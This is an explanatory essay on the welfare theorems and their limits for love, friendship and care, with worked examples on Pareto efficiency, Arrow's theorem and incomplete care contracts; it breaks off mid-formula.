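# Do Markets Align Private Wants with Social Welfare? The Argument and Its Limits for Love, Friendship and Care

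## The claim that markets serve the common good, and three doubts about love

In a market, people exchange goods and services, usually for money. Since the eighteenth century, economists and philosophers have defended versions of the claim that people who trade only for their own ends will, under the right conditions, also serve one another without anyone directing them to. In the twentieth century, economists proved one version mathematically. The claim is most convincing for goods like bread, shoes and steel. It is less clear whether it extends to love, friendship and care, because people mostly get these from particular people outside any market, and often suspect that payment would spoil them.

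The best-known statement of the idea comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith. In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of "their regard to their own interest", not their benevolence. Smith observed that a person in a commercial society constantly needs help from many people, yet a lifetime is "scarce sufficient to gain the friendship of a few persons". People can get the help that friends alone cannot provide through bargains, in which each side offers something the other wants. Being able to trade also leads people to specialise. A hunter who is good at making bows finds that he gets more venison by trading them than by chasing deer, so he makes bows for a living. In Smith's account, nobody foresaw or intended the general prosperity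 that follows from this specialisation. Smith added that even a beggar uses the money he is given to buy things.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) points out, Smith argued that trade draws on a motive that reaches further than the benevolence people show to family and friends, so it can work between people who are not friends. He was not claiming that people are entirely selfish, and nothing in the passage implies that the baker's motive could supply friendship.

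Others had made a harsher case before him. Medieval Christians in Europe usually held that trade fed on greed and gluttony. Bernard Mandeville (1670–1733), a Dutch-born physician who settled in London, accepted the charge but concluded that these vices benefited the public. He published a poem about a hive of bees in 1705 and reissued it with commentary in 1714 as *The Fable of the Bees: or, Private Vices, Publick Benefits*. The bees are vain, extravagant and dishonest, and they prosper. Luxury employs a million of the poor and "odious Pride a Million more". When the bees complain about cheating, Jove makes them all honest. Lawyers, jailers and locksmiths lose their work at once. Then the bees stop spending to impress each other, the building trade collapses, the price of land falls, and the few who remain fly off to live plainly in a hollow tree.

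This works through spending, because the money one bee spends out of vanity pays another bee's wages. Mandeville even claimed that the carpenters, bricklayers and smiths who rebuilt London after the Great Fire had as much cause to rejoice as its victims had to complain. An enlarged edition in 1723 led the Grand Jury of Middlesex to denounce the book for promoting irreligion and immorality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*.

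Mandeville counted wealth, power and employment as public benefits. He granted that a person with few desires and a kind temper is more at ease and better loved at home, and his ruined bees end up "Blest with Content and Honesty". But he complained that such qualities do nothing for a nation's greatness, writing that "Few Virtues employ any Hands". So one of the earliest arguments for the public value of self-interest already allowed that how rich a society is can differ from how well its members' lives go, and Mandeville treated "kind Affections" as contributing to the members' lives rather than to the society's wealth.

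Mandeville did not think vice was useful without government. He wrote that it is beneficial "when it's by Justice lopt and bound", and in the book's closing sentence he credited "the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician". Scholars still disagree about how much government he had in mind. F. B. Kaye, who edited the book in 1924, read him as an early advocate of leaving trade alone, whereas the economist Jacob Viner thought he held the conventional belief in state direction of trade. The editor's notes in Econlib's edition trace Smith's paragraph on the butcher and the baker to the second part of Mandeville's book. Smith's version doesn't depend on vice, since a baker can pursue his own interest without cheating or showing off.

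### What Smith meant by an invisible hand

Smith wrote of "an invisible hand" only twice in the works he published himself, each time about a particular case. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), a proud landlord looks over his fields and imagines eating the whole harvest. He cannot eat as much as he desires, so he has to pass the rest to the people who prepare his food, run his palace and look after his trinkets. Smith thought an invisible hand thus leads the rich to spread the necessities of life nearly as evenly as if everyone had owned an equal share of the earth. In *The Wealth of Nations*, a merchant could invest abroad but prefers the security of investing at home. He thereby adds to his own country's revenue, "an end which was no part of his intention". Smith claimed only that such a merchant "frequently" does more for society than if he had meant to.

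The landlord's story is about who gets food and the merchant's is about where capital goes, and neither is a general theory of prices. Smith's first readers would probably also have associated the phrase "invisible hand" with religion. *Adam Smith and the History of the Invisible Hand* reports that by far the most common use of the phrase involved a reference to God.

The wider meaning came later. Paul Samuelson, the American economist whose 1948 textbook made the phrase popular, attributed to Smith the principle that individuals achieve the best good of all by pursuing their own selfish good. Samuelson called this an "unguarded conclusion" and thought it had done almost as much harm as good, but the label remained in use. Kennedy (2009), in *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand*, argued that Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek had reinvented a modest metaphor, the first two to support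 mathematical models of capitalism and Hayek to support his idea of an order that emerges without a planner. Klein (2009), in *In Adam Smith's Invisible Hands*, replied that Smith's uses are consistent with one another and that the phrase is a fair tag for the merits of liberty, whether or not Smith intended it as one. Klein is right that a label can be useful whatever its origin. But Kennedy's history leaves little basis for citing Smith's authority for the view that markets serve everything people value, so that view needs its own argument.

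### Three steps from trade to the common good

The argument that markets serve the common good has three premises: markets satisfy people's preferences, satisfying preferences promotes welfare, and everything that matters to people can enter the market. Some defenders of markets rely instead on a right to do as one likes with one's property, a separate argument that could hold even if markets did little for anyone's welfare.

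A preference is a ranking of options. Someone who chooses tea over coffee prefers tea, and she satisfies that preference when she gets the tea. Suppose frost kills half the strawberry crop and the price of strawberries rises. A jam maker who can use plums equally well switches to them. A family that wants strawberries for a birthday pays the higher price, and a grower in a warmer valley hurries her fruit to market. None of them has to know about the frost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the coordination argument for markets: prices carry scattered information about what people want and so help goods reach the places where people want them most. A companion argument is about incentives, because the grower earns more by hurrying.

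Economists usually judge the result by Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Suppose one child at lunch has an apple but would rather have a pear, and another has a pear but would rather have an apple. The outcome is inefficient until they swap, because both could gain. But the standard is undemanding. If a third child grabbed all the food and wanted every bite, that outcome would also be Pareto efficient, because sharing any of it would make him worse off.

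The modern mathematical result, the first welfare theorem, is that competitive markets produce Pareto-efficient outcomes under certain conditions. These include equal access to information, stable preferences, no one-sided bargaining power and no externalities. An externality is an effect of a choice that falls on people who are not party to it and is not reflected in the price. For example, noise from a bar that serves drinks late may keep a neighbour awake, but she has no say in the sale and the price of the drinks does not reflect her lost sleep. The theorem's conditions never fully hold in practice, so a defender of real markets has to argue that coordination and incentives still work well enough without them.

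Even if markets satisfy people's preferences, the argument also needs preferences to be a good guide to welfare, which means how well a person's life goes for that person. They often are, but a hiker who drinks from a stream that she wrongly believes to be clean gets what she prefers and then falls ill. Habit can also lead people to prefer what harms them. Mandeville noted that snuff and tobacco kept thousands of families in work while doing "infinitely more hurt than good" to the people addicted to them. Critics add that sellers can shape the wants they satisfy, steering people towards whatever is profitable to supply. One of them, David George, uses the term "preference pollution" for cases where this gives people preferences that they would not choose to have if they thought about it.

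The usual defence is that people judge their own good better than officials do. Smith made a similar argument about investment, where he trusted the individual on the spot over any statesman. This is a strong reason to let people choose, but it does not show that every choice benefits the chooser. This is especially clear when people act out of love. A daughter who spends two years of evenings nursing her father may be doing what she prefers, all things considered, and still be making her own life worse. Social welfare combines the welfare of many people, so assessing it also requires someone to decide how to weigh her loss against her father's gain, and Pareto efficiency provides no rule for doing so.

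The remaining step in the argument, usually unstated, is that everything of value can enter the market. But markets are only one way people provide for each other. The economic historian Karl Polanyi listed three more: reciprocity between people in symmetrical relations, redistribution by a central authority, and production for one's own use. Friendship depends largely on reciprocity. Someone who helps a friend move house is not selling labour below the going rate, and might well be offended if the friend offered to pay it.

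Things without a price can still affect people's decisions. When a hospital offers a nurse an extra evening shift, she weighs the wage against dinner with her children, and she may turn the shift down because she values the dinner more. But her decision may not reflect what the dinner is worth to the children, who are not party to the deal, because their interests count only as far as she considers them.

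### Three doubts about love, friendship and care

Someone who calls friendship priceless may mean that money cannot buy it, that nothing can replace it, or that no sum of money can measure its value. Writers on markets often treat these as the same claim, but each needs its own evidence and can be true while the others are false.

Money cannot buy a good if the payment destroys it. This happens when the good consists partly in the other person's reason for giving it, as with affection. The standard example, which the philosopher Michael Sandel uses, is the hired friend. But the doubt also applies to goods that are easy to replace and measure. Suppose a tenant needs a candid reference from a former landlord. Two former landlords know her equally well, so either will do, and she knows exactly what the letter is worth to her because it saves her a £300 deposit. If she pays for a favourable reference,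 it is no longer candid.

A good is fungible if another thing with the same relevant qualities can replace it without loss. A litre of petrol is fungible, and so is a ten-pound note. A dead father's watch is not, at least to his son. If the son found it in a pawnshop, he could buy it, and the payment would take nothing away from it. He might pay at most £900, but an identical watch from the same factory would not replace it. A person can accept compensation for something that nothing can replace, so £900 could leave him equally content without being a substitute for the watch.

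The doubt about measurement can also apply without the other two. A family hires a nurse from an agency, at £180 a night, to sit with a dying mother. The fee does not spoil the relief that the nurse brings, and a colleague with the same skill and manner would serve just as well. Yet the family may be unable to say what sum would be exactly as good as a peaceful night for their mother. This may be because they have no scale on which to place both, rather than because the sum is enormous. Paying the fee shows only that they would rather have the nurse than the £180. A rising fee might eventually reveal their limit, as a sceptic will point out, but if they stopped paying because they had run out of money, that limit would measure their savings.

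Each doubt weakens the argument for markets in a different way. If payment destroys a good, the good cannot be traded, and efficient trade in everything else does nothing to provide it. An irreplaceable good can be traded, but without competition, which depends on many sellers offering comparable things; only one's own brother can offer his company. If no sum of money can measure a good's value, the good may still have a price, but the price is poor evidence of that value.

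The word "care" covers both the work of looking after somebody and the concern that may go with it. Money buys the work. Parents pay a childminder, and the payment need not stop her from doing the job well or growing fond of the child. After two years the child may be attached to her, and an equally qualified stranger could not then fully replace her. A government worried about payment might discourage paid childcare altogether. If the problem is replacing the childminder, the better policy would be to allow the payment and help her stay.

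## What the welfare theorems prove

The argument for markets starts from the premise that trade satisfies people's preferences. The strongest support for this premise comes from the welfare theorems, which are two results about a mathematical model of a market. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto stated an early version of the first theorem in 1906, and Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu independently published more rigorous proofs in 1951. The first theorem's proof is short and shows why each of its conditions matters.

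### A market with two people

The simplest version describes an exchange economy, where people trade the goods they start with and produce nothing. A person's endowment is what she starts with, and a bundle is any combination of goods. Every good has a price, which everyone treats as fixed, and a person's budget is what her endowment would sell for at those prices. In a competitive equilibrium, each person has the bundle she most prefers among those she can afford, and the total amount people want of each good equals the amount available.

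MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) introduces both theorems to students using just two people and two goods. Suppose Ann has 6 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, written (6,2), and Ben has (2,6). Each ranks bundles by the utility ln x + ln y, where x is kilos of rice, y is kilos of beans and ln is the natural logarithm. A little more rice adds utility at a rate of 1/x per kilo, so each extra kilo adds less than the one before. The rate for beans is 1/y. At (6,2), Ann therefore gains three times as much from a little more beans as from the same amount of rice. Ben is in the opposite position, so both can gain if Ann trades rice for Ben's beans.

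To find the equilibrium, let beans cost 1 per kilo and rice cost p. Only the ratio matters, since doubling both prices would also double everyone's budget. When Ann has the best bundle she can afford, an extra penny spent on rice adds as much utility as an extra penny spent on beans. Otherwise she would shift her spending. So 1/(px) = 1/y, which gives px = y, and she spends half her budget on each good. Her budget is 6p + 2, so she wants 3 + 1/p kilos of rice. Ben's budget is 2p + 6, so he wants 1 + 3/p kilos. Together they want 4 + 4/p kilos, and there are 8, so p = 1. Both budgets are then worth 8, and each person buys (4,4). Ann gives Ben 2 kilos of rice for 2 kilos of beans, and each person's utility rises from ln 12, about 2.48, to ln 16, about 2.77.

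### Why no other division is better for everyone

The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In the example, no other division of the rice and beans would make Ann better off without making Ben worse off. Since ln x + ln y equals ln xy, Ann prefers a bundle to (4,4) only if its two amounts multiply to more than 16. Two positive numbers whose product is more than 16 add up to more than 8, so any bundle she prefers costs more than her budget of 8. Ben is no worse off only if his amounts multiply to at least 16, and such a bundle costs at least 8. Together, the two new bundles would therefore cost more than 16, but all the available rice and beans cost exactly 16.

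The general proof uses the same reasoning for any number of people and goods. Take a competitive equilibrium, and suppose that another way of sharing out the same goods would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

1. Anyone who is better off has a new bundle that costs more than her budget. If she could have afforded it, she would have bought it.
2. Everyone else has a new bundle that costs at least as much as their budget. Suppose one of them, Carl, had a new bundle that he liked as much as his old one and that cost less than his budget. He could have used the spare money to buy a slightly different bundle that he liked even more. But his equilibrium bundle was the best he could afford, so this is impossible.
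3. The new bundles together therefore cost more than everyone's budgets together. Those budgets add up to the value of all the goods there are.
4. But the new bundles consist of exactly those goods, so at the same prices they cost exactly that amount. This is a contradiction, so no such way of sharing out the goods exists.

Carl's case depends on an assumption called local nonsatiation, which says that for any bundle there is another, as close to it as you like, that the person strictly prefers. Without it, the theorem can fail. Suppose bread is the only good. Dora has 10 loaves but has no use for more than 3, and Ed has 2 loaves and wants more. At any price, Dora may as well keep all 10, since no bundle is better for her, and Ed can afford only the 2 he already has. This is a competitive equilibrium, but giving Ed 7 of Dora's loaves would help him without making her worse off. The assumption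 is mild when there are many goods, because a person who has enough bread usually wants something else.

In the proof, "better off" means only that someone has a bundle she prefers, so the theorem does not support the further premise that satisfying preferences promotes welfare.

The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, either. Arrow and Debreu took up that question in a joint paper presented to the Econometric Society in December 1952. One of their results is, roughly, that an equilibrium exists if everyone starts with some of every good, given further assumptions about preferences and production. The proof of efficiency also requires the total value of all goods to be finite. In models where new generations keep arriving for ever, the total can be infinite, and a competitive equilibrium may then be inefficient.

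The argument changes little when production is added. If every firm chooses the output that earns it the most profit at the equilibrium prices, no other production plan could raise the total value of the goods available, so none could supply the more expensive bundles.

### An efficient outcome that is very unequal

If Ann instead starts with 7 kilos each of rice and beans, and Ben with 1 kilo of each, there are still 8 kilos of each good, and the same calculation gives a price of 1. Ann's budget is 14, and since she spends half on each good, she buys exactly what she already has. Ben does the same with his budget of 2. Nobody trades, and by the first theorem the outcome is efficient, although Ann has seven times as much of everything as Ben.

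Suppose a planner wanted to maximise a weighted sum of the two utilities, counting Ann's seven times and Ben's once. The planner would move rice to Ann until a little more rice added the same amount to the weighted sum whoever received it. Extra rice adds to the sum at a rate of 7/x if Ann receives it and 1/x if Ben does, where x is the amount the recipient already has. These rates are equal when Ann has seven times as much rice as Ben, so she gets 7 of the 8 kilos and he gets 1. The beans are divided the same way. This is the market outcome, and the weights of 7 to 1 match the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's, 14 to 2. When Ann and Ben started with (6,2) and (2,6), their wealth was equal, so the market outcome maximised the unweighted sum.

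The weights match wealth exactly because the utilities are logarithmic. In a more general model with smooth utilities and diminishing returns, a person's weight is one divided by the utility an extra pound would bring her. An extra pound usually matters less to a rich person, so the weights still tend to favour the rich.

The price does not reflect this difference. When Ann has (7,7) and Ben has (1,1), each would give up one kilo of beans per kilo of rice in a small trade, so the price of 1 matches the rate at which both are willing to trade. But a little more rice adds utility seven times as fast for Ben as for Ann. Someone who added up what people are willing to pay would count the two gains as equal.

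Saying that Ann counts seven times as much as Ben assumes that their utilities are on the same scale. If we divided all of Ben's utility numbers by seven, he would rank every bundle as before, but equal weights would now produce the same outcome. We cannot tell from what people buy which scale is right. Still, most people would judge that a kilo of rice matters more to someone who has one kilo than to someone who has seven, and anyone who makes that judgement should not treat efficiency as a measure of social welfare.

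### Redistributing before trade

The usual reply to this inequality is the second welfare theorem. Blaug, in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, describes it as the claim that every Pareto-efficient allocation is an equilibrium of a perfectly competitive economy, provided that endowments and property rights can be redistributed. A government that prefers (4,4) for each person could take 6 kilos of rice from Ann and give them to Ben. Ann would then have (1,7) and Ben (7,1). Both bundles are worth 8, and the two would trade to (4,4). The government has to set people's wealth correctly, but can leave them to decide through trade who eats what.

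This theorem needs an extra condition, convexity. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Convexity makes it possible to draw a straight boundary between the combinations of goods that could make people better off and those that are available, and the slope of that boundary gives the prices. Some ordinary preferences are not convex. A person may be equally happy with a job in Leeds or in Lisbon but less happy splitting every week between the two.

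If preferences are not convex, there may be no prices that support an efficient outcome. Suppose Ben cooks a dish that uses equal amounts of rice and beans, so extra rice is useless to him without beans. Ann prefers a large amount of one food to a mix, and ranks bundles by x² + y², where x and y are kilos of rice and beans. This gives 32 for 4 kilos of each but 64 for 8 kilos of rice alone. If they each have 4 kilos of both foods, the outcome is efficient, because Ann can gain only by taking food that Ben needs. But no prices would make Ann content with this bundle. At equal prices she would exchange all her beans for rice, and at any other prices she would sell all of the more expensive food and end up with more than 8 kilos of the cheaper one.

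Carrying out the redistribution is a bigger problem. The theorem requires lump-sum transfers, which Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, describes as taxes and subsidies whose size does not depend on anything the individual can change. A tax that depends on people's behavior gives them a reason to change that behavior. Suppose Ann grew her rice instead of simply having it. If the government takes half of every harvest, she may plant less, leaving less rice for everyone.

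A charge of £500 on every adult would be a lump-sum tax, but it would take as much from Ben as from Ann. To help Ben without discouraging Ann, the government would have to tax her on how much she could grow, regardless of how much she actually grew. But officials can see a harvest much more easily than a talent for farming, and if Ann knew they were taxing talent, she would have a reason to hide hers.

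Stiglitz argues that efficiency cannot be separated from fairness in the way economists have often concluded from the second theorem, because governments lack the information that lump-sum transfers require. If the separation held, he explains, nobody could object to capitalism on the grounds that it leaves too much wealth in too few hands, since the government could redistribute wealth and leave the rest to the market. Without lump-sum transfers, redistribution may still be worthwhile, but a government must weigh the lost production against the gains to the poor, and the theorem does not show how to do that.

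### Hayek's argument from knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) defended prices without relying on either theorem. He objected that the mathematical approach begins by assuming that someone knows all the resources, all the methods of production and everyone's preferences. With that knowledge, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. In reality, the knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and a theory that assumes it is all in one place skips the problem an economy has to solve.

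The knowledge Hayek had in mind is mostly local and short-lived. A shipper knows which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might be best placed to gather scientific knowledge. But he thought statistics could not convey local knowledge to a central planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. He concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision, but that this person also needs to know something about conditions elsewhere.

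Prices supply the missing information in brief, as they did for the jam maker who knew nothing of the frost. In Hayek's example, users of tin don't need to know whether someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has disappeared. When some of them switch to substitutes, the substitutes become scarcer too, so the adjustment spreads to people who never buy tin.

Hayek admitted that these adjustments are probably never perfect in the economist's sense, and he regarded the theory of equilibrium as only "a useful preliminary to the study of the main problem". His defence can therefore hold even when the theorems do not apply. Incomplete knowledge violates one of the first theorem's conditions, but Hayek argued that prices are useful because knowledge is incomplete.

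Hayek was arguing against economists such as Oskar Lange, who defended a socialism in which a planning board would set prices, and his argument is most persuasive as a case against central planning. It does not show how close a market comes to the best outcome or rule out taxes, public services or help within families. Prices also reflect only the wants that people have the money to act on. When food becomes scarce, a poor household may cut back first because it cannot pay, even if it needs the food more. Some local knowledge also never affects prices. A daughter may know exactly what calms her father at night, but this affects prices only if she buys or sells something because of it.

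### When the conditions do not hold

The first theorem requires complete markets, price-taking, full information and no externalities, and the proof fails in a different way without each of them.

Markets are complete if everything that people's preferences depend on has a price, including goods for delivery next year and payments due only if some event occurs, such as a house fire. The proof relies on the claim that anything a person would prefer to what she chose costs more than she can afford. This claim makes no sense for things that nobody sells, such as most of the care that relatives give each other.

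Price-taking means that nobody can influence the price. This is unrealistic with only two traders, so it is better to imagine a thousand people like Ann and a thousand like Ben. Suppose instead that there is only one Ann, and that, starting from (6,2), she sets the price of rice and lets Ben buy as much as he likes. Her best price is about 1.46 kilos of beans for a kilo of rice. She ends up with about 4.95 kilos of rice and 3.54 of beans, which she prefers to (4,4), while Ben has about 3.05 and 4.46. Ben would still give up to 1.46 kilos of beans per kilo for a little more rice, and Ann would gain from selling it at any price above 0.71. Both could benefit from another trade, but Ann does not offer it because she would have to lower the price of all the rice she sells, which would leave her worse off.

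Without full information, people may not get the bundles they think they are choosing. A buyer who cannot tell a sound van from a faulty one may pay for a sound van and get a faulty one. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete, a government can generally find a policy that makes some people better off and nobody worse off, even if it knows no more than the traders do. For example, drivers with car insurance have less reason to be careful, so some of them drink more, and the resulting accidents raise everyone's premiums. A tax on alcohol may reduce accidents enough to leave everyone better off.

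The no-externalities condition requires each person's preferences to depend only on her own bundle. If smoke from Ben cooking his beans reaches Ann's window, she may be better off when he has fewer beans, which she cannot bring about by choosing a different bundle for herself. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that they could reach an efficient outcome by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bargaining is often very difficult and costly, especially when many people with different interests are involved. Public goods, such as public security, cause a related problem. Nobody can exclude a neighbour from the benefit, and one person's safety does not use up another's, so each person has a reason to let others pay.

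Stiglitz accepts the logic of the theorems but doubts that they describe modern economies. His main evidence is unemployment, because the basic model of competitive equilibrium either predicts or assumes full employment. Some economists reply that the unemployed have chosen not to work at the wages on offer. He finds that hard to take seriously as an explanation of the Great Depression. He also rejects the view that markets become efficient once governments have dealt with mass unemployment, comparing it to the belief that anyone who is not in hospital with a high fever is perfectly healthy.

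This is good evidence against treating the theorems as a description of the economy, but it does not show that another system would do better. A fair comparison considers each system as it would actually work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing a flawed market with an ideal bureaucracy, or a perfect market with a corrupt one.

If one of the theorem's conditions cannot hold, a government may make things worse by getting markets to satisfy more of the others. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956 in their theory of the second best.

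More competition brings a market closer to the theorem's conditions, but it can reduce the net gain to society when production causes untaxed pollution. Suppose a factory makes dye beside a river, and buyers will take Q tonnes if the price is 10 − Q thousand pounds a tonne. Each tonne costs £2,000 to make and does £4,000 of damage downstream, and the government cannot tax the pollution. A monopolist earns the most by selling 4 tonnes at £6,000 each. Those 4 tonnes are worth £32,000 to buyers, cost £8,000 to make and do £16,000 of damage, for a net gain of £8,000. If competing firms enter, the price falls to £2,000 and sales rise to 8 tonnes. The dye is then worth £48,000 to buyers, but it costs £16,000 to make and does £32,000 of damage, so the net gain is zero.

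With other numbers, competition would have helped, so each case needs its own calculation. If companionship has no price, for example, making the markets for everything else more competitive could help or harm people overall.

### Ranking outcomes for a whole society

The outcome is Pareto efficient both when Ann and Ben each have (4,4) and when Ann has (7,7) and Ben has (1,1). Choosing between the two requires a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole society. A weighted sum of utilities is one such rule, but it requires someone to compare Ann's gains with Ben's. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins rejected such comparisons, and Lange cited this as a reason to judge outcomes by Pareto's standard. A natural alternative is to use only each person's own ranking of the outcomes.

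Majority voting, the obvious way to do this, can produce a cycle. Suppose three sisters are choosing between Athens, Bergen and Cork for a holiday together. One ranks them Athens, Bergen, Cork; another ranks them Bergen, Cork, Athens; and the third ranks them Cork, Athens, Bergen. Two of the three prefer Athens to Bergen, two prefer Bergen to Cork, and two prefer Cork to Athens, so whichever city they choose, a majority would rather go to one of the others.

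Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society, and he asked for three further properties. If everyone prefers one option to another, society should rank it higher. Society's ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. And there should be no dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants. Arrow's impossibility theorem is that no rule has all these properties when there are at least three options.

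A points system can break the requirement about pairs. Suppose each person's favourite gets 2 points, the next option 1 and the last 0. Three friends rank the holidays Athens, Bergen, Cork, and two rank them Bergen, Cork, Athens. Bergen wins by 7 points to Athens's 6. If the two friends who like Bergen best then decide that Cork is worse than Athens, Athens wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank Athens against Bergen.

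One response is to drop one of Arrow's requirements, and the one about pairs may not be worth keeping. A more direct response is to use more information than rankings contain. Rankings show that Ben prefers (4,4) to (1,1) and that Ann prefers (7,7) to (4,4), but not how much either of them cares or whose gain is larger. A weighted sum of utilities uses this extra information, so Arrow's theorem does not rule it out, provided that someone is willing to compare one person's gains with another's.

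People make rough comparisons of this kind all the time. Stiglitz notes that, despite Arrow's result, people broadly agree on some questions, for example that something would be wrong with a society that left half its citizens unemployed. When two brothers discuss which of them should spend the week with their sick mother, they consider how much each would have to give up and whose company she needs more. If each of them only ranked the options, they would lose the information they most need to decide.

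## Why the theorems do not reach most care

Even if the two brothers hired a carer for their mother, the first welfare theorem usually would not apply to her care as it does to rice and beans, because care rarely meets the theorem's conditions on externalities, complete markets and information.

### Strangers benefit from other people's children

Raising children benefits people other than their parents, because children grow up to be workers and taxpayers. A man who never had children may one day draw a state pension funded by taxes that other people's children pay. In *Valuing Children*, the economist Nancy Folbre challenges what she regards as the conventional view among economists, that parents have children for the same reason they get pets, mainly to enjoy their company. On that view, parents would receive the benefits of raising children as well as bear the costs. Crooked Timber's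 *Are Children Public Goods?* presents Folbre as concluding that people who give little time or money to raising children free-ride on the parents who do.

Folbre therefore compares children to public goods. The comparison holds insofar as people receive a pension whether or not they have raised a child, but it is weaker because a pound of tax that goes to one pensioner cannot also go to someone else.

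Parents pay most of the costs of raising children. LendingTree, an American financial company, put average spending on a child up to the age of 18 at $297,674 in 2025. The company did not explain its method, and Dollars & Sense's *The Underestimated "Price of Parenting"* argues that the figure is too low. The figure leaves out pregnancy and birth, which cost about $18,865 on average in 2018–2020, and the cost of preparing a child to earn a decent living. Most such estimates also ignore parents' time. Folbre values this time at what a comparable substitute would cost. That method puts a price on the cooking and supervising, but not on anything the child values in having her own parent do it.

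Parents may do enough for their children even when taxpayers also benefit. Suppose a mother could give up one evening shift a week for a year to read with her son. She would lose £3,000 in pay, and the evenings are worth £2,500 to her, including her concern for him, so she keeps the shift. If the reading would help him learn more and later pay extra tax worth £1,000 today, the evenings would be worth £3,500 to her and the taxpayers together, which is more than the lost pay, so her choice is inefficient. But if the evenings were worth £3,200 to her, she would read with him anyway. The taxpayers would then gain £1,000 without contributing, which might be unfair but would not be inefficient.

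The boy himself has the most to gain. He might be willing to repay his mother out of his higher adult earnings, but a six-year-old cannot sign a contract. This is a missing market as well as an externality, and it would remain even if nobody else ever paid tax.

### Care that nobody can buy

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list caring for one's own children among the things that people value but cannot fully trade. A father can pay a childminder to put his daughter to bed, and the childminder may do it well, but the girl then gets the childminder's care rather than his. His own care is not for sale, although his employer will pay him for his time if he works late.

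Without a price, care has nothing that can rise when it becomes scarce, as the price of strawberries did after the frost. If many fathers in a town start working late, their children see less of them, but no price rises to give the fathers a reason to come home. Childminders may raise their fees, which gives parents some reason to work less. However, those fees reflect the cost of replacing the childcare a father would have done, and they would be the same whether or not his children missed him.

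Redistributing wealth before trade, as in the second welfare theorem, does not solve this problem either. A government can help a hungry child get more food by giving her family money. If it gives money to an orphan, her guardians can buy her a good home and a good education, but they cannot buy her parents' attention.

### Why contracts for care stay incomplete

Hired care has a price, but the buyer may be unable to tell what she is paying for. Economists treat this as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The ideal solution would be a complete contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that such contracts are routinely impossible. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys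 the crop.

Some gaps exist because people cannot foresee everything, and others because drafting and enforcing more terms would cost too much. In care, the most serious gaps exist because people often cannot prove what happened. Suppose the brothers' contract requires the carer to be patient and attentive. Their mother will know within a day or two whether the carer is. But if the carer disagrees, a judge has only two conflicting accounts. Economists call the carer's patience observable but not verifiable. If the mother has dementia, her sons may not even be able to observe it, since she cannot tell them and they see the carer only when they visit. The contract therefore covers what they can check, such as arriving at nine, giving the tablets and recording the baths.

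People can sometimes enforce an incomplete contract without a court. In what economists call a relational contract, the penalty for behaving badly is losing a valuable relationship. If the brothers can see that their mother is unhappy, they can hire someone else, so a carer who wants to keep the job has a reason to be patient. This works best when the person receiving care can judge it and easily change carers, but a frail nursing home resident may be able to do neither.

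Another solution is to sell the agent the whole project. A taxi owner can rent out a cab for a fixed fee and let the driver keep all the fares, so the driver gains by working well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that this can achieve the best possible outcome if the agent does not mind risk and has enough money to pay up front. It cannot work for the brothers, because an attentive afternoon produces comfort for their mother, which the carer cannot collect as a driver collects fares.

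### When a bonus makes care worse

The brothers might decide to pay extra for what they can measure and hope the rest is done well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that this can backfire because a bonus affects how workers divide their attention among the parts of a job, as well as how hard they work. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

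Suppose the carer divides an 8-hour day between baths, which take an hour each, and attention, which means talking, listening and noticing when something is wrong. The value of the day is √(ba), where b and a are the hours she spends on baths and attention. The brothers can count baths but cannot measure attention. On flat pay, the carer has no financial reason to favour either task. She spends 4 hours on each, and the day's value is √16, or 4. If the brothers pay a bonus for each bath, she gives 7 baths and has 1 hour left for attention. The value falls to √7, about 2.65, although the brothers count three more baths.

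She keeps an hour for attention because she gets some satisfaction from it. If her satisfaction is ln b + ln a, the formula used for Ann and Ben, then without a bonus she would choose 4 hours of baths and 4 of attention. A bonus worth 6/7 of a unit of satisfaction per bath moves her to 7 hours of baths and 1 of attention. At that point another hour of baths would add 1/7 + 6/7 = 1 to her satisfaction, the same as another hour of attention.

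Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a stricter case, in which the worker cares how long she works but not which tasks she does. On a fixed wage, she is content to work up to a certain number of hours and to divide them as her employer asks. Any bonus for the measurable task, however small, leads her to drop the other task entirely. The carer would give 8 baths and no attention, and her day's work would be worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job has no value without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

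They also derive a more general formula for cases where the best contract leaves the worker doing some of both tasks. In simplified notation, it is

best bonus = (V₁ − kV₂) / (1 + R).

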